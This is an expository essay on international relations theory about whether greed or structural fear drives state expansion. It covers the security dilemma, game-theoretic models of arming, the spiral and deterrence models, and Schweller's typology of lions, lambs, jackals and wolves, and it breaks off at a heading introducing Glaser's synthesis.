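# Greedy and security-seeking states: whether motives or structure drive expansion

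## What counts as a greedy or a security-seeking state

In the study of international relations, a security seeker is a state that values expansion only as a way to protect what it has. A greedy state will make sacrifices to expand for other reasons, such as land, wealth, rank or influence. Historians and political scientists use the distinction to explain conquest, but they disagree about how much each kind of state accounts for. Some hold that conquest requires a greedy state, while others hold that fear among states with no common government could be enough to cause it.

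Suppose a state invades its neighbour and takes a province. The government may have wanted the province because it has iron mines, because its people speak the conqueror's language, or because a victory there would raise the state's standing. Or the government may have had no use for the province and taken it only because the neighbour's army could cross it and reach the state's capital in three days. The campaign might look the same on a map and kill the same number of people in either case.

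Philosophers call a goal final if someone wants it for its own sake and instrumental if someone wants it as a means to something else. In the account built on fear, the government wants the province as a means to safety. In the account built on desire, it wants the province's iron mines, but these are themselves a means to wealth. The Swiss-American scholar Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, pointed out that safety can be instrumental too, since a nation may want security for the sake of something higher, such as individual liberty. The two accounts therefore differ on a fairly narrow point, which is whether the government would still have any reason to want the province if the safety of what it already holds were no concern.

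Other governments have to guess whether a state is greedy or insecure, because the remedies differ. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, as the political scientist Charles Glaser (2024) put it in *Fear Factor*. If the state is insecure, the same threats and weapons may add to the fear that drives it. Americans argued for decades about which kind of state the Soviet Union was. Glaser recalled in the magazine GW Research (2011) that hawks thought it highly revisionist and favoured competitive military policies, while doves thought it largely insecure and favoured cooperation that would reduce its fears.

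### The basic terms

Anarchy, in this literature, is the absence of any authority above states that can protect them or enforce their agreements. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and often live at peace for long periods. Structure is the wider term for the conditions that all states face regardless of what they want, mainly anarchy and the distribution of power. Expansion means gaining control over additional land, resources or governments. Conquest is the plainest form, but Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, also described states that interfere in their neighbours' domestic politics to create an ideological buffer, as Austria did in Italy under its minister Metternich. Building weapons is not expansion, though it may prepare for it.

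Wolfers (1951), in *The Pole of Power and the Pole of Indifference*, noted that the real actors behind a state's decisions are groups of decision-makers, who are influenced by lobbyists and ordinary citizens, among others. Glaser treats the state as a single rational actor and concedes that this is inaccurate. The simplification lets a theorist ask what such an actor would do in given circumstances. Inside a real government, a general may want a province for its hills, while a finance minister may want it for its iron. Calling that state greedy means that reasons other than safety carried weight in the decision.

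Wolfers defines security as some degree of protection for values a nation has already acquired. Objectively, it is the absence of threats to those values, and subjectively, the absence of fear that someone will attack them. The subjective sense is the relevant one for judging motives, so a government that seizes a province because it mistakes a harmless neighbour for a threat is still a security seeker.

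"Greedy" is likewise a technical term and implies no moral judgment. Wolfers put the "mad Caesars" who want glory whatever the consequences in the same class as idealistic statesmen who would go to war to liberate an enslaved people, because both seek new values even if doing so makes them less secure. Both would count as greedy in Glaser's sense. So would a government that fights to recover a province lost a generation ago, however good its claim, if it wants the province for anything beyond safety. Glaser cautions in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that greedy states may also seek security.

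The words "what it has" are a weak point in the definition of a security seeker because they can cover so much. Wolfers observed that nations protect rank, respect, possessions and special privileges as well as their independence. An empire that fights for its colonies is also protecting what it has, whatever led it to take them. Land taken for safety then needs guarding too, so a government could build a very large empire while justifying each step as a search for security. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that at every discussion there was a new sphere to guard, and that the gateways of India were "getting further and further away from India".

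### Why "revisionist" is ambiguous

Many writers speak of revisionist and status quo states instead. A revisionist state seeks to change the existing distribution of goods or rules, and a status quo state accepts it. These terms describe a state's aims but not its reasons for them. In 1923 France, which had much to gain from preserving the peace settlement of 1919, occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. Wolfers used the case to show that a status quo power may behave much like an "imperialist" one when it is dissatisfied with how safe it is. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, adopted the terms "greedy" and "not-greedy", which he admitted were awkward, partly to avoid this ambiguity about motives. A state content with its borders may still launch a war for security, and "expansionist" does not distinguish states that want to expand out of greed from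 those that want to expand for security.

The word "revisionist" can also mislead in the two best-known theories in the field, defensive and offensive realism. Both belong to realism, the school that puts power at the centre of relations between states. According to defensive realism, which builds on Kenneth Waltz's work of 1979, moderate policies usually serve a state's security best. According to offensive realism, which John Mearsheimer set out in 2001, security requires as much power as a state can get. Rynning and Ringsmose (2008), in *Why Are Revisionist States Revisionist?*, describe the defensive version as assuming that all states are status quo players and the offensive version as assuming that all are revisionists. They also note that both theories share the core assumption that states want to survive. On that assumption, the revisionists of offensive realism are security seekers,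 and a reader who took "revisionist" to mean "greedy" would misunderstand the theory. Later typologies further distinguish revisionist states by whether they object to the distribution of power or to the rules of the international order.

Wolfers's older pair of terms suits the dispute better. Self-preservation covers a nation's efforts to keep the values it already enjoys, and self-extension covers its efforts to gain values it does not yet have. He reserved "security" for the expectation of keeping things. He remarked that nobody would say Nazi Germany became or felt more secure as its hopes of successful conquest rose. The terms describe goals better than acts. When France occupied the Ruhr, it sought a new gain to protect what it already had, but an observer who looked only at the troops would have classified the occupation as self-extension. Glaser's terms deal with this problem by classifying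 a state according to why it values the gain.

### The guaranteed-safety test

Jervis argues that countries that are not self-sufficient worry about supplies in wartime, and that this partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. If an international authority could guarantee access to those supplies, he argues, this motive for control would disappear. His reasoning suggests a test of motive for any expansion: would the government still want the territory if someone could guarantee the safety of everything it already had?

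Let *g* be the province's value to the government apart from safety, *s* the value of the safety that holding it would add, and *c* the expected cost of taking it. The government takes the province when *g* + *s* is greater than *c*. A perfect guarantee of safety reduces *s* to zero. For a pure security seeker, *g* is also zero, so it has no reason to attack. For a greedy state, *g* is above zero, and it will still attack if *g* alone exceeds *c*.

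Greed and fear can both contribute to a conquest. Suppose a government expects to lose 10 by seizing a province, and values its mines at 7 and its defensible hills at 6. It seizes the province because 13 is more than 10, but if its safety were assured it would not, because 7 is less than 10. This state is greedy, but fear was still necessary for the conquest. If the mines and the hills had each been worth 12, either motive would have been enough alone. A historian may therefore establish what kind of state it was without establishing what caused a particular conquest, or the reverse.

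A guarantee could also reduce the losses a state expects from attacking. The risk of losing its own territory in a counterattack helps restrain a greedy state, and a guarantee that held even for aggressors would remove that risk. If the risk made up 4 of the 10 in the example, the expected losses would fall to 6 and the state would attack for the mines alone. The test should therefore be how much a government would still be willing to give up for the province, not simply whether it would attack. A security seeker would give up nothing, while a greedy state would give up something, though perhaps less than an attack would require.

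The test cannot be run because, under anarchy, nobody can guarantee a state's security. The guarantee would have to cover supplies as well as borders, and it would have to last. Jervis stresses that leaders cannot bind their successors and that a friendly neighbour may become dissatisfied later. Evidence about motive is therefore always indirect, but the test is still useful for defining what that evidence must show.

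### Four combinations of greed and insecurity

Since greed and insecurity are separate properties, a state can have either, both or neither.

| State | What it does as things stand | What it would do if someone guaranteed its safety |
|---|---|---|
| Not greedy, secure | Keeps to its borders | The same |
| Not greedy, insecure | Arms, looks for allies, and may seize land that would make it safer | Lose its reason to expand |
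| Greedy, secure | Expands where the prize is worth the cost | Much the same, since it had little fear to lose |
| Greedy, insecure | Expands for the prize, for safety, or for both together | Expand only where the prize alone is worth the cost |

Two older models of conflict each cover one type of adversary. In the spiral model, states that seek only security frighten each other into hostility, so the adversary is insecure but not greedy. In the deterrence model, an aggressor attacks because its opponents seem weak or irresolute, so the adversary is greedy and secure. Glaser, who took this pairing from Jervis, objected in 1992 that it overlooks states that are both greedy and insecure. The omission matters for policy. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* argues that unilateral concessions to a secure greedy state are always a mistake. But restraint might calm an insecure greedy state more than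 it weakens the defender, and only a detailed model of the case could show which effect is larger.

Glaser acknowledges that the four rows are a simplification. Greed and insecurity both come in degrees, and the political scientist Randall Schweller later placed states on a scale of how much they want. Insecurity is also hard to reduce to one number. A state that sees a minor threat to its vital interests is not obviously more or less insecure than one that sees major threats to secondary interests, and the two might need quite different treatment.

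A harder problem for historians is that greed and insecurity can have a common source. Glaser suggests that a government that judges its situation badly may justify greedy acts as self-defence and then come to believe the justification. Or it may exaggerate the hostility around it because it does not see that its own greedy policies provoked the alliances against it. In either case the fear is real by the time of the next war, and the guaranteed-safety test would detect it. But because the test identifies only the motive for a particular act at the time, it would not show whether an earlier act of greed led to the fear.

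### Three claims about fear

People debating whether motives or structure drive expansion often conflate three claims of very different strength: that fear can cause arms rivalry, that it can cause conquest, and that it has caused most conquest.

The argument that fear causes arms rivalry rests on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Germany therefore had reason to worry whatever the British intended. Two frightened states could build ships against each other for decades without either taking territory.

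A government that conquers a province out of fear must believe that its neighbour may attack, that holding the province would make an attack less likely or less successful, and that no less drastic measure would do as well. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* argues that these conditions can hold. One state might move into part of a buffer zone, prompting its adversary to occupy the rest. A pure security seeker that faces a greedy adversary might also find expansion useful, or even choose war if war would leave the adversary relatively weaker.

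The buffer zone and the greedy adversary support different conclusions. If security seekers conquer only when a greedy state is present, then greed is still part of the explanation, even though the conqueror is not greedy. Structural theorists need the stronger result that fear produces conquest even when no state is greedy. Glaser thinks uncertainty about motives can sustain such fear. He adds that even a state that everyone knows to be a pure security seeker may alarm its neighbour, because it might attack out of fear of that neighbour. The danger would disappear only if the neighbour knew both that the state wants only security and that it is not afraid.

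Finding out whether fear has caused most conquest would require judging motives across many wars, because showing that fear can cause conquest does not show how often it has. Wolfers accepted that a status quo power might use force to become safer. But in 1952 he doubted that any country had ever started a preventive war on grounds of security, unless Hitler's attacks qualified, and he thought that many had gone to war for other values. He gave no count to support this impression. Mearsheimer cites a count, reproduced by Rynning and Ringsmose, in which the side that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980. This bears on whether attacking is worthwhile, but the count would be the same whether all 63 initiators had been greedy or all had been afraid.

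Proof that a government planned a war does not establish its motive. Some historians argue that Germany wanted to expand and deliberately provoked war in 1914, and readers often take this to refute the spiral model. Glaser replies that it shows only that the war was not mainly an accident. To refute the model, a historian would also have to show that insecurity did not cause Germany's interest in war.

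## The structural view: fear alone can set states against each other

Structural theorists try to explain conflict without assuming that any state wants what its neighbour has. John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, saw the nuclear rivalry of his day as an extreme form of a problem as old as history. Wherever groups live side by side without a higher authority, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it. Each gathers power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst in turn. The cycle continues because no group ever feels entirely safe.

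Suppose two states, A and B, are both content with their borders. A cannot be certain what B intends, and even if it could, B might have a different government in ten years. So A enlarges its army as a precaution. B's generals can count A's tanks but cannot tell that A wants them only for defence, since they would serve equally well for an invasion. B therefore enlarges its own army, and A has to spend more to be as safe as it was at the start. Wright (2021), in *Tribalism Among Nations*, quotes Jervis's 1976 remark that states seeking to defend themselves "get too much and too little". They get too much because they gain the ability to attack, and too little because the neighbours they alarm will also arm.

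Neither state has made a mistake so far, but mistakes can make the rivalry worse. Jervis describes leaders who do not realise that their arms frighten others and assume that everyone knows they are peaceful, so they take any objection as proof of bad intentions. At US Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear it, just as only burglars need fear a law against burglary, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because the British often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

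### The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Jervis explains the problem with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Each would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit, but if one runs after a rabbit, those who stay get nothing. For two states, staying at the post is like showing restraint, and chasing the rabbit is like arming. The tables below rank each state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each cell.

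| Stag Hunt | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma differs only in that each state's favourite outcome is to be armed while the other is not.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, state A does better by arming whatever state B does. If B doesn't arm, A prefers being the only armed state (a payoff of 4) to mutual restraint (3). If B arms, A prefers arming too (2) to being the only unarmed state (1). B reasons the same way, so both arm, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. Jervis notes that restraint can become rational if the states expect to play the game indefinitely. A sceptic could object that wanting to be the only armed state is already a kind of greed.

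The Stag Hunt avoids this objection because both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. A will restrain if it expects B to restrain, because 4 beats 3, and it will arm if it expects B to arm, because 2 beats 1. Mutual arming is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing course alone, even though both rank mutual arming third. A might expect B to arm because B could misunderstand the situation, act on impulse or distrust some third state, and if A voices this suspicion, B has more reason to arm.

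A security seeker might also have the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, though by its own reasoning this was better for Britain than both building. If Britain would also have preferred being the only one to build over neither building, it had the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma for defensive reasons.

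How much doubt does it take to ruin peace in a Stag Hunt? Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, answer this with a model in which a state is either normal, with Stag Hunt preferences, or bad, which means that it arms whatever the other does. Let mutual restraint be worth 1 to a normal state and mutual arming 0. A state that arms against a restrained neighbour gets *a*, which is less than 1, and a state that restrains itself against an armed neighbour loses *l*. Suppose A thinks B is bad with probability *p*, and expects B to restrain itself if it is normal. Then A expects (1 − *p*) − *pl* from restraint and (1 − *p*)*a* from arming. Restraint is at least as good only if

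*p* ≤ (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *l*).

If the rankings in the Stag Hunt table are treated as payoffs and rescaled, *a* and *l* are both 0.5, and A can tolerate doubt of up to one half. If being caught unarmed were much worse, say *l* = 4.5, the limit would fall to one tenth. Both states' doubts must be below the limit for them to stay unarmed. If B is sure that A is normal but A's doubt about B is above the limit, A will arm, and B, knowing about that doubt, will arm too.

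This can happen even if no state is bad. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out, the calculation is the same whether *p* is the true chance that B is bad or only what A believes it to be. The model thus produces the rivalry that structural theorists describe without any greedy state, provided that states think one is possible. Even below the limit, mutual arming remains an equilibrium, so two states could trust each other's motives completely and still arm because each expected the other to.

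Letting one state move first can help. Jervis argued that a state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. In the sequential version of the model, again with *a* and *l* at 0.5, the first state restrains itself even if its doubt is as high as two thirds, because it knows the second state would arm in response to arming. This advantage disappears if the second state mistakes restraint for arming a third of the time.

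When Acemoglu and Wolitzky repeat the game, two normal states eventually learn to trust each other if a state knows when its restraint has been misread, but otherwise a single misreading can start a long or even permanent conflict. Andrew Kydd had concluded from a one-shot model that tragic spirals between security seekers probably make up a small share of conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky question that conclusion based on their result, but they acknowledge that researchers know little about how often real governments misread each other, so the result does not establish that the share is large.

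### From arms to territory

In both games, the states arm but take no land. Jervis treats expansion as a further problem, absent from the Stag Hunt. A satisfied state may seek wartime supplies and ideological buffers, and may also try to control or neutralise the land along its borders so that an attacker cannot use it. Other states with interests there may then feel more exposed. Possessions also create new frontiers. Once Britain had taken India, it had to treat Russia as a neighbour, and it had to keep other powers from threatening South Africa and, later, Egypt to protect the sea route to India.

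Commitments and beliefs can have similar effects. After the First World War, France promised to defend allies in Eastern Europe, which it could do only by attacking Germany. An army capable of that would have worried even a peaceful German government. Some leaders have believed that a state must expand to survive. Jervis quotes a minister who told Catherine the Great, "That which stops growing begins to rot."

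States under the same anarchy face these pressures to different degrees. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could safely wait for an aggressor to show its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so it interfered early and often. Jervis attributes the difference to Austria's greater vulnerability and does not assume that Austria was greedier.

Jervis's clearest example of an attack for defensive reasons is France in 1799. According to the account he quotes, the Directory, which then governed France, wanted no new conquests. It wanted to protect the Republic and its satellites in Holland, Switzerland and Italy, and believed that only an offensive could break up the coalition against it. Jervis concludes that France had to go to war unless its neighbours could offer another way to be safe. But France had gained the satellites in earlier wars,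 so the example shows how fear can lead a state to attack in defence of an empire without showing that fear led it to acquire that empire.

Under anarchy, doubt about other states' intentions may be enough to explain why states arm, but a structural theorist who wants to explain conquest also has to show that arms or alliances would not make states as secure. Jervis thinks the security dilemma is at its worst when expansion is the only route to security, because satisfied states must then behave like aggressors. Whether expansion is the only route depends on geography, commitments and how easy it is to attack, which vary between states and periods.

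### The spiral and deterrence models

Jervis's 1976 book contrasted the spiral and deterrence models, which give opposite advice to a government with a hostile neighbour. The table follows *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on the book, and uses the earlier definitions of the two opponents.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent | Wants security and is afraid | Wants more and is looking for weakness |
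| How conflict grows | Threats make the opponent more hostile, which leads to more threats | Concessions lead to larger demands, and the opponent ignores later warnings |
| Prescription | Conciliate | Stand firm and threaten punishment |
| If the other model is true | The aggressor takes the concessions as weakness and asks for more | The frightened state arms and becomes more aggressive |

A government that misjudges a neighbour's motives may find the mistake hard to discover. If it threatens a frightened neighbour and the neighbour becomes more hostile, it may conclude that it was right to think the neighbour aggressive. The opposite error can be just as harmful. Jervis argues that British leaders, partly because of their views on the causes of the First World War, were inclined to think that Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that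 was content with the status quo.

Whether to conciliate an opponent may depend on more than whether it is greedy. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, some aggressors do not see themselves as aggressors, and conciliation may be safer with them. Concessions are riskier when the opponent is strong, because it is more likely to think that its threats produced them. They are also riskier when they give the opponent resources it can use to take more.

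Conciliation can also fail with a security-seeking state. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) gives the example of two states that each feel safe only with the larger army, so no agreement could satisfy both. Jervis calls a rivalry "deep" if both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but circumstances make that safety unattainable. Trying to conciliate a state that nothing can reassure may be as dangerous as appeasing an aggressor.

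The two models could each be right about different opponents, so they need not compete as general theories. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) thought the spiral and deterrence theorists of the Cold War disagreed mainly about Soviet intentions. He complained that the spiral theorists assumed the Soviet Union was basically a status quo power but offered little or no evidence for it.

Theorists also disagree about whether a spiral requires mistakes. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts fuelled by misperception and puts tragic spirals that come from security competition in a separate category. The notes on Jervis's book offer three explanations for spirals: people underestimate their own part in provoking others, schoolbooks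 flatter the nation, and leaders wrongly expect other states to give in to threats. All three concern what people believe, so a spiral that depended on them would not be caused by structure alone.

### Planning for the worst and planning for the likely

Leaders who make none of these mistakes still have to decide how seriously to take an attack that might never come. In *Dueling Realisms*, Stephen Brooks (1997) shows that realists disagree about how states do this. Neorealists, who follow Waltz, assume that the mere possibility of attack governs what states do. Postclassical realists, as Brooks calls them, assume that states consider how probable an attack is.

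Neorealists give three reasons for planning for the worst: war can destroy a state, other states' intentions are uncertain and can change, and a state can rely only on its own defences. Brooks replies that a rational state could accept all three and still not prepare for every possible attack, because defence is expensive and a small risk may be worth taking for a large economic gain. He cites Britain in the mid-1930s, the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and Ukraine in the 1990s as states that put economic capacity ahead of maximum military protection.

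Brooks concludes that neorealism's explanations depend more on the worst-case assumption than on anarchy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula helps show why. A state that always planned for the worst would arm if it had any doubt at all, so its limit for *p* would be zero. If *a* is fixed, the limit approaches zero only as *l*, the loss from being caught unarmed, grows without bound. Jervis thought that this loss was usually bearable, since states are much harder to destroy than people. He quotes Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared for the country in wartime, that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". Worst-case planning makes more sense for a small state that a neighbour could overrun in a week.

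Brooks also argues that neorealists appeal to human nature, just as the older realists they criticise did. Hans Morgenthau, a leading classical realist, explained conflict by a human craving to dominate others. In Brooks's view, neorealists replace this craving with another psychological assumption, that people are highly fearful. He suggests that neorealists may assume so much fear because they tacitly agree with Morgenthau that people are aggressive. If so, their theory still depends on the acquisitive motive it was supposed to do without.

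## Schweller's view: conflict needs states that want more

The American political scientist Randall Schweller made the same charge more directly a year before Brooks's article, in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). He argued that if every state wanted only to keep what it had, no state would have anything to fear. Theories that assume all states seek only security therefore cannot explain the threat they start from. Schweller compared a world of such states to one that had never known crime, where the idea of security would mean nothing.

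Schweller's main target was Waltz, who held in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that in crucial situations states are ultimately concerned with security, not power. In the same passage, Waltz credited Morgenthau with recognising that people who compete for scarce goods without an arbiter will struggle for power, even if nobody's desires are evil. But people who compete for scarce goods want something they do not yet have, and Schweller thought neorealists had lost sight of this.

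Schweller (1994) had already described the bias in *Bandwagoning for Profit*. He wrote that modern realists typically assume states will sacrifice a lot and take great risks to protect what they have, but will sacrifice and risk little to get more. Waltz allowed that states might pursue profit or power, but only once their survival was assured. Schweller replied that Philip II, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Hitler and others risked their states' survival to improve their position. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, finds a similar assumption in that theory, which depends on treating national survival as an absolute goal.

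### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

Schweller proposed that states differ in how much they want. Let *x* be how much a state will sacrifice to extend its values and *y* how much it will sacrifice to defend the values it already has, each measured from 0 to some maximum *n*. The state's interest is *x* − *y*, which is negative for a status quo state and positive for a revisionist one. Schweller named four types of state after animals. The numbers below are invented examples with *n* set to 10.

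| Type | *x* | *y* | *x* − *y* | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 1 | 9 | −8 | Resists aggressors, or leaves the job to others |
| Lamb | 1 | 2 | −1 | Appeases, follows the trend or keeps its distance |
| Jackal | 9 | 7 | 2 | Supports a stronger state for a share of the gains |
| Wolf | 10 | 2 | 8 | Attacks even at great risk |

Lions are usually great powers that created the existing order and benefit from it. They will do most of the fighting against a wolf, unless they think someone else will. Lambs will not sacrifice much for anything, often because they are weak or their societies are divided. A lamb that keeps its distance hopes the aggressor will be exhausted or satisfied before attacking it.

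Schweller's jackals are states that want more but also value what they have, so they avoid risk and let others do the fighting. His wolves are states that find their present condition intolerable and have little fear of losing it. Schweller quotes Hitler telling his commanders in August 1939 that Germany had nothing to lose, while its opponents would risk a great deal and could gain little.

The difference *x* − *y* is not enough to predict what a state will do. A state with *x* = 8 and *y* = 9 scores −1, the same as the lamb in the table, but it would sacrifice nearly as much to expand as the jackal would. Schweller's descriptions of the animals use both *x* and *y*.

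He also defines revisionist states in two ways that can conflict. On the scale, a revisionist state values what it covets more than what it has. But he adds that for such states, the gains from expanding for reasons other than security exceed the costs of war. If the costs of war were 6, the state with *x* = 8 would gain by fighting, although the scale counts it as a status quo power. A state could therefore start a war out of greed even though it values what it has more than what it covets.

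### Why states join the stronger side

Waltz defined balancing as allying with the weaker side and bandwagoning as joining the stronger. He expected states to balance, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. Stephen Walt surveyed alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia and found balancing much more common than bandwagoning, but he defined bandwagoning as siding with the source of danger.

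Schweller objected that Walt's definition biased his result. Walt had studied how states respond to serious threats, so he left out states that faced no such threat and chose their allies for gain. In Schweller's view, states balance to avoid losses, and do so reluctantly because it is expensive. They usually bandwagon because they expect to gain, and can do so even when no one threatens them.

Louis XIV recruited allies this way. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, he promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary. Napoleon combined rewards with force. After defeating the Russian army at Friedland in 1807, he offered Tsar Alexander an expanded frontier and control of Finland and European Turkey in return for help against England.

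Hitler used rewards to keep a strong coalition from forming against Germany. In 1936 he told the Italian minister Galeazzo Ciano that any change in the Mediterranean balance of power must favour Italy. Mussolini wanted to dominate the Mediterranean, an aim Britain and France did not support. Hungary received parts of Slovakia and Ruthenia under the Munich settlement of 1938, and the rest of Ruthenia when Germany broke up Czechoslovakia in March 1939. By mid-April it had joined the Anti-Comintern Pact with Germany and Japan and left the League of Nations. After Germany's victories in May 1940, the Japanese slogan was "Don't miss the bus", because the French and Dutch colonies in Southeast Asia now seemed within reach.

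Stalin's greedy and security motives are harder to separate. In 1940 the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, urged him to help restore the European balance of power. Stalin answered that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany and that he would try to prevent its return. That answer sounds revisionist, but Schweller also suggests that the Soviet Union may have signed its 1939 pact with Germany for security, either to divert a German attack or to leave Britain and France to balance against Germany. He quotes the historian Roy Douglas, who noted that the spoils also made Hitler's junior partners better able to resist him if he later turned on them.

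Romania seems to have joined the Axis mainly from fear. Schweller classifies it as a lamb that wanted protection from the Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria, all of which had claims on its territory. The case still fits his larger argument, because Romania's fear came from neighbours that wanted more.

Hitler's partners are good evidence that a theory of alliances based only on fear leaves out an important motive, but they do not show how common that motive is. Schweller believes that states bandwagon more often than Walt and Waltz suggest, though he gives examples rather than a count. Because the leading state, Germany, was itself greedy, the case also cannot show whether a Europe of only security seekers would have stayed at peace.

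### The balance of interests

Schweller calls his theory "balance of interests". For a single state, this means the comparison between *x* and *y*; for the whole system, it means the strength of the status quo states relative to the revisionist ones. Suppose five great powers each have a fifth of the total military strength. If all five are lions, Schweller expects the system to be stable. If three are revisionists acting together, they have 60 per cent of the strength, and he expects them to overturn the existing order eventually. The distribution of power is the same in both cases, so it alone gives no reason to expect different outcomes.

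Schweller's historical example is the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers managed their affairs together after 1815. In his view, they did so because all of them were tired of war and accepted the peace settlement. Rivalry over the balance of power returned with the Crimean War, when a stronger France no longer accepted that settlement.

In 1994 Schweller thought a new concert of major powers was likely because they were coming to agree on an acceptable status quo. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall 2022), written after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, groups Putin's Russia with Napoleonic France and Hitler's Germany as aggressors willing to take great risks. Schweller could answer that Russia's interests had changed, but his scale only classifies states by what they want at a given time. He would need another theory to predict when a satisfied state will become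 dissatisfied.

For Schweller, a concert requires that all the great powers be *known* to accept the status quo. This partly supports structural theorists, because it implies that satisfied powers might still compete if they did not know the others were satisfied.

### Whether fear needs an actual predator

The theorist Alexander Wendt also used predatory states to explain how anarchy becomes competitive. Glaser replies in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that a weaker assumption, uncertainty about motives combined with a security dilemma, is enough. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model supports this claim as it applies to arming.

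A supporter of Schweller could argue that states that had never encountered a greedy state would have little reason to suspect one. But real governments know about Napoleon and Hitler, so past greed might still make states fear each other even if all are now content. Glaser also notes that knowing a neighbour's present motives cannot rule out future greed. If Andrew Kydd is right that security seekers can recognise each other, doubts about present motives, at least, should fade, which would strengthen Schweller's case.

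Taken strictly, the claim that security seekers would have nothing to fear is too strong, since mutual arming is an equilibrium of the Stag Hunt even between states that trust each other's motives. But such states would have every reason to negotiate a way out, so this equilibrium seems a weak basis for explaining centuries of conquest. Schweller returned to these questions in *The Logic and Illogic of the Security Dilemma and Contemporary Realism* (2010), a reply to the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, who had argued that realists' conclusions do not follow from their premises.

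Schweller and Glaser also disagree about what happens when there is a greedy state. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* reports Schweller's view that no security dilemma exists in that case, and argues that one still can. Suppose A and B want only security, while C is greedy. If A arms against C, B cannot be sure that A will never use the weapons against B. A may also want part of B's territory as a barrier against C. Glaser notes that a security seeker facing a greedy adversary has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences rather than Stag Hunt preferences. C's greed could thus lead to conflict between A and B, although neither is greedy.

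Glaser nonetheless calls the argument about greedy states the one serious challenge to the theory of the security dilemma. If most of the states that caused major wars were greedy, the theory could be logically sound and still explain little of history.

### Whether Waltz assumed a peaceful world

Waltz's defenders can argue that Schweller attacked a simpler theory than Waltz's. Glaser points out that Waltz assumed states seek at least security and may have other goals. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, agrees with Schweller that the states in Waltz's theory would have little cause for conflict if they acted rationally. Aggressors would expect others to unite against them, so starting a war to gain power would seldom make sense. But Waltz did not assume that states are rational. He thought they often behaved recklessly and that the international system then punished them.

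This defence is a problem for anyone who wants to explain expansion by structure. Mearsheimer traces much of the recklessness in Waltz's account to domestic politics, such as a powerful interest group with a bad idea. The theory would then explain why Germany and Japan failed to dominate their regions, but explaining why they tried would also require a theory of domestic politics.

### The risk of naming the animal afterwards

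Critics can also object that Schweller's types are easy to assign once the outcome is known. If Italy counts as a jackal because it joined Germany, that label cannot explain why it joined. Schweller admits that "status quo" and "revisionist" are hard terms to apply, and some of his labels look doubtful. He lists France in the 1930s as a lamb that bandwagoned with Hitler, yet France declared war on Germany in September 1939. The label much better suits the French government that made terms after the defeat of 1940.

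The objection is weaker when evidence of a state's aims predates its choice of ally. Hungary, for example, wanted back land it had lost after the First World War well before Hitler could offer any of it. To test the theory properly, a researcher would have to classify every state from such evidence before looking at which side it joined.

### How competition could produce greedy states

Even if Schweller is right that conflict needs states that want more, structure might help explain why such states exist. Rendall argues that survival is fairly easy, since Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands dropped out of great-power competition and survived. Remaining a great power is much harder, and the states that manage it tend to behave as if they were trying to maximise their influence. Their leaders need not consciously aim for this. They may fight for a religion or a nation, but states whose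 beliefs encourage expansion are more likely to become great powers.

Rendall adds that domestic competition can work in the other direction, because voters in liberal states care strongly about security and tend to elect politicians who do too. On this account, Schweller's wolves would exist and would really be greedy rather than just fearful, but competition between states would help explain why so many of the strongest states have been wolves.

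## Glaser's view: motives, power and information together

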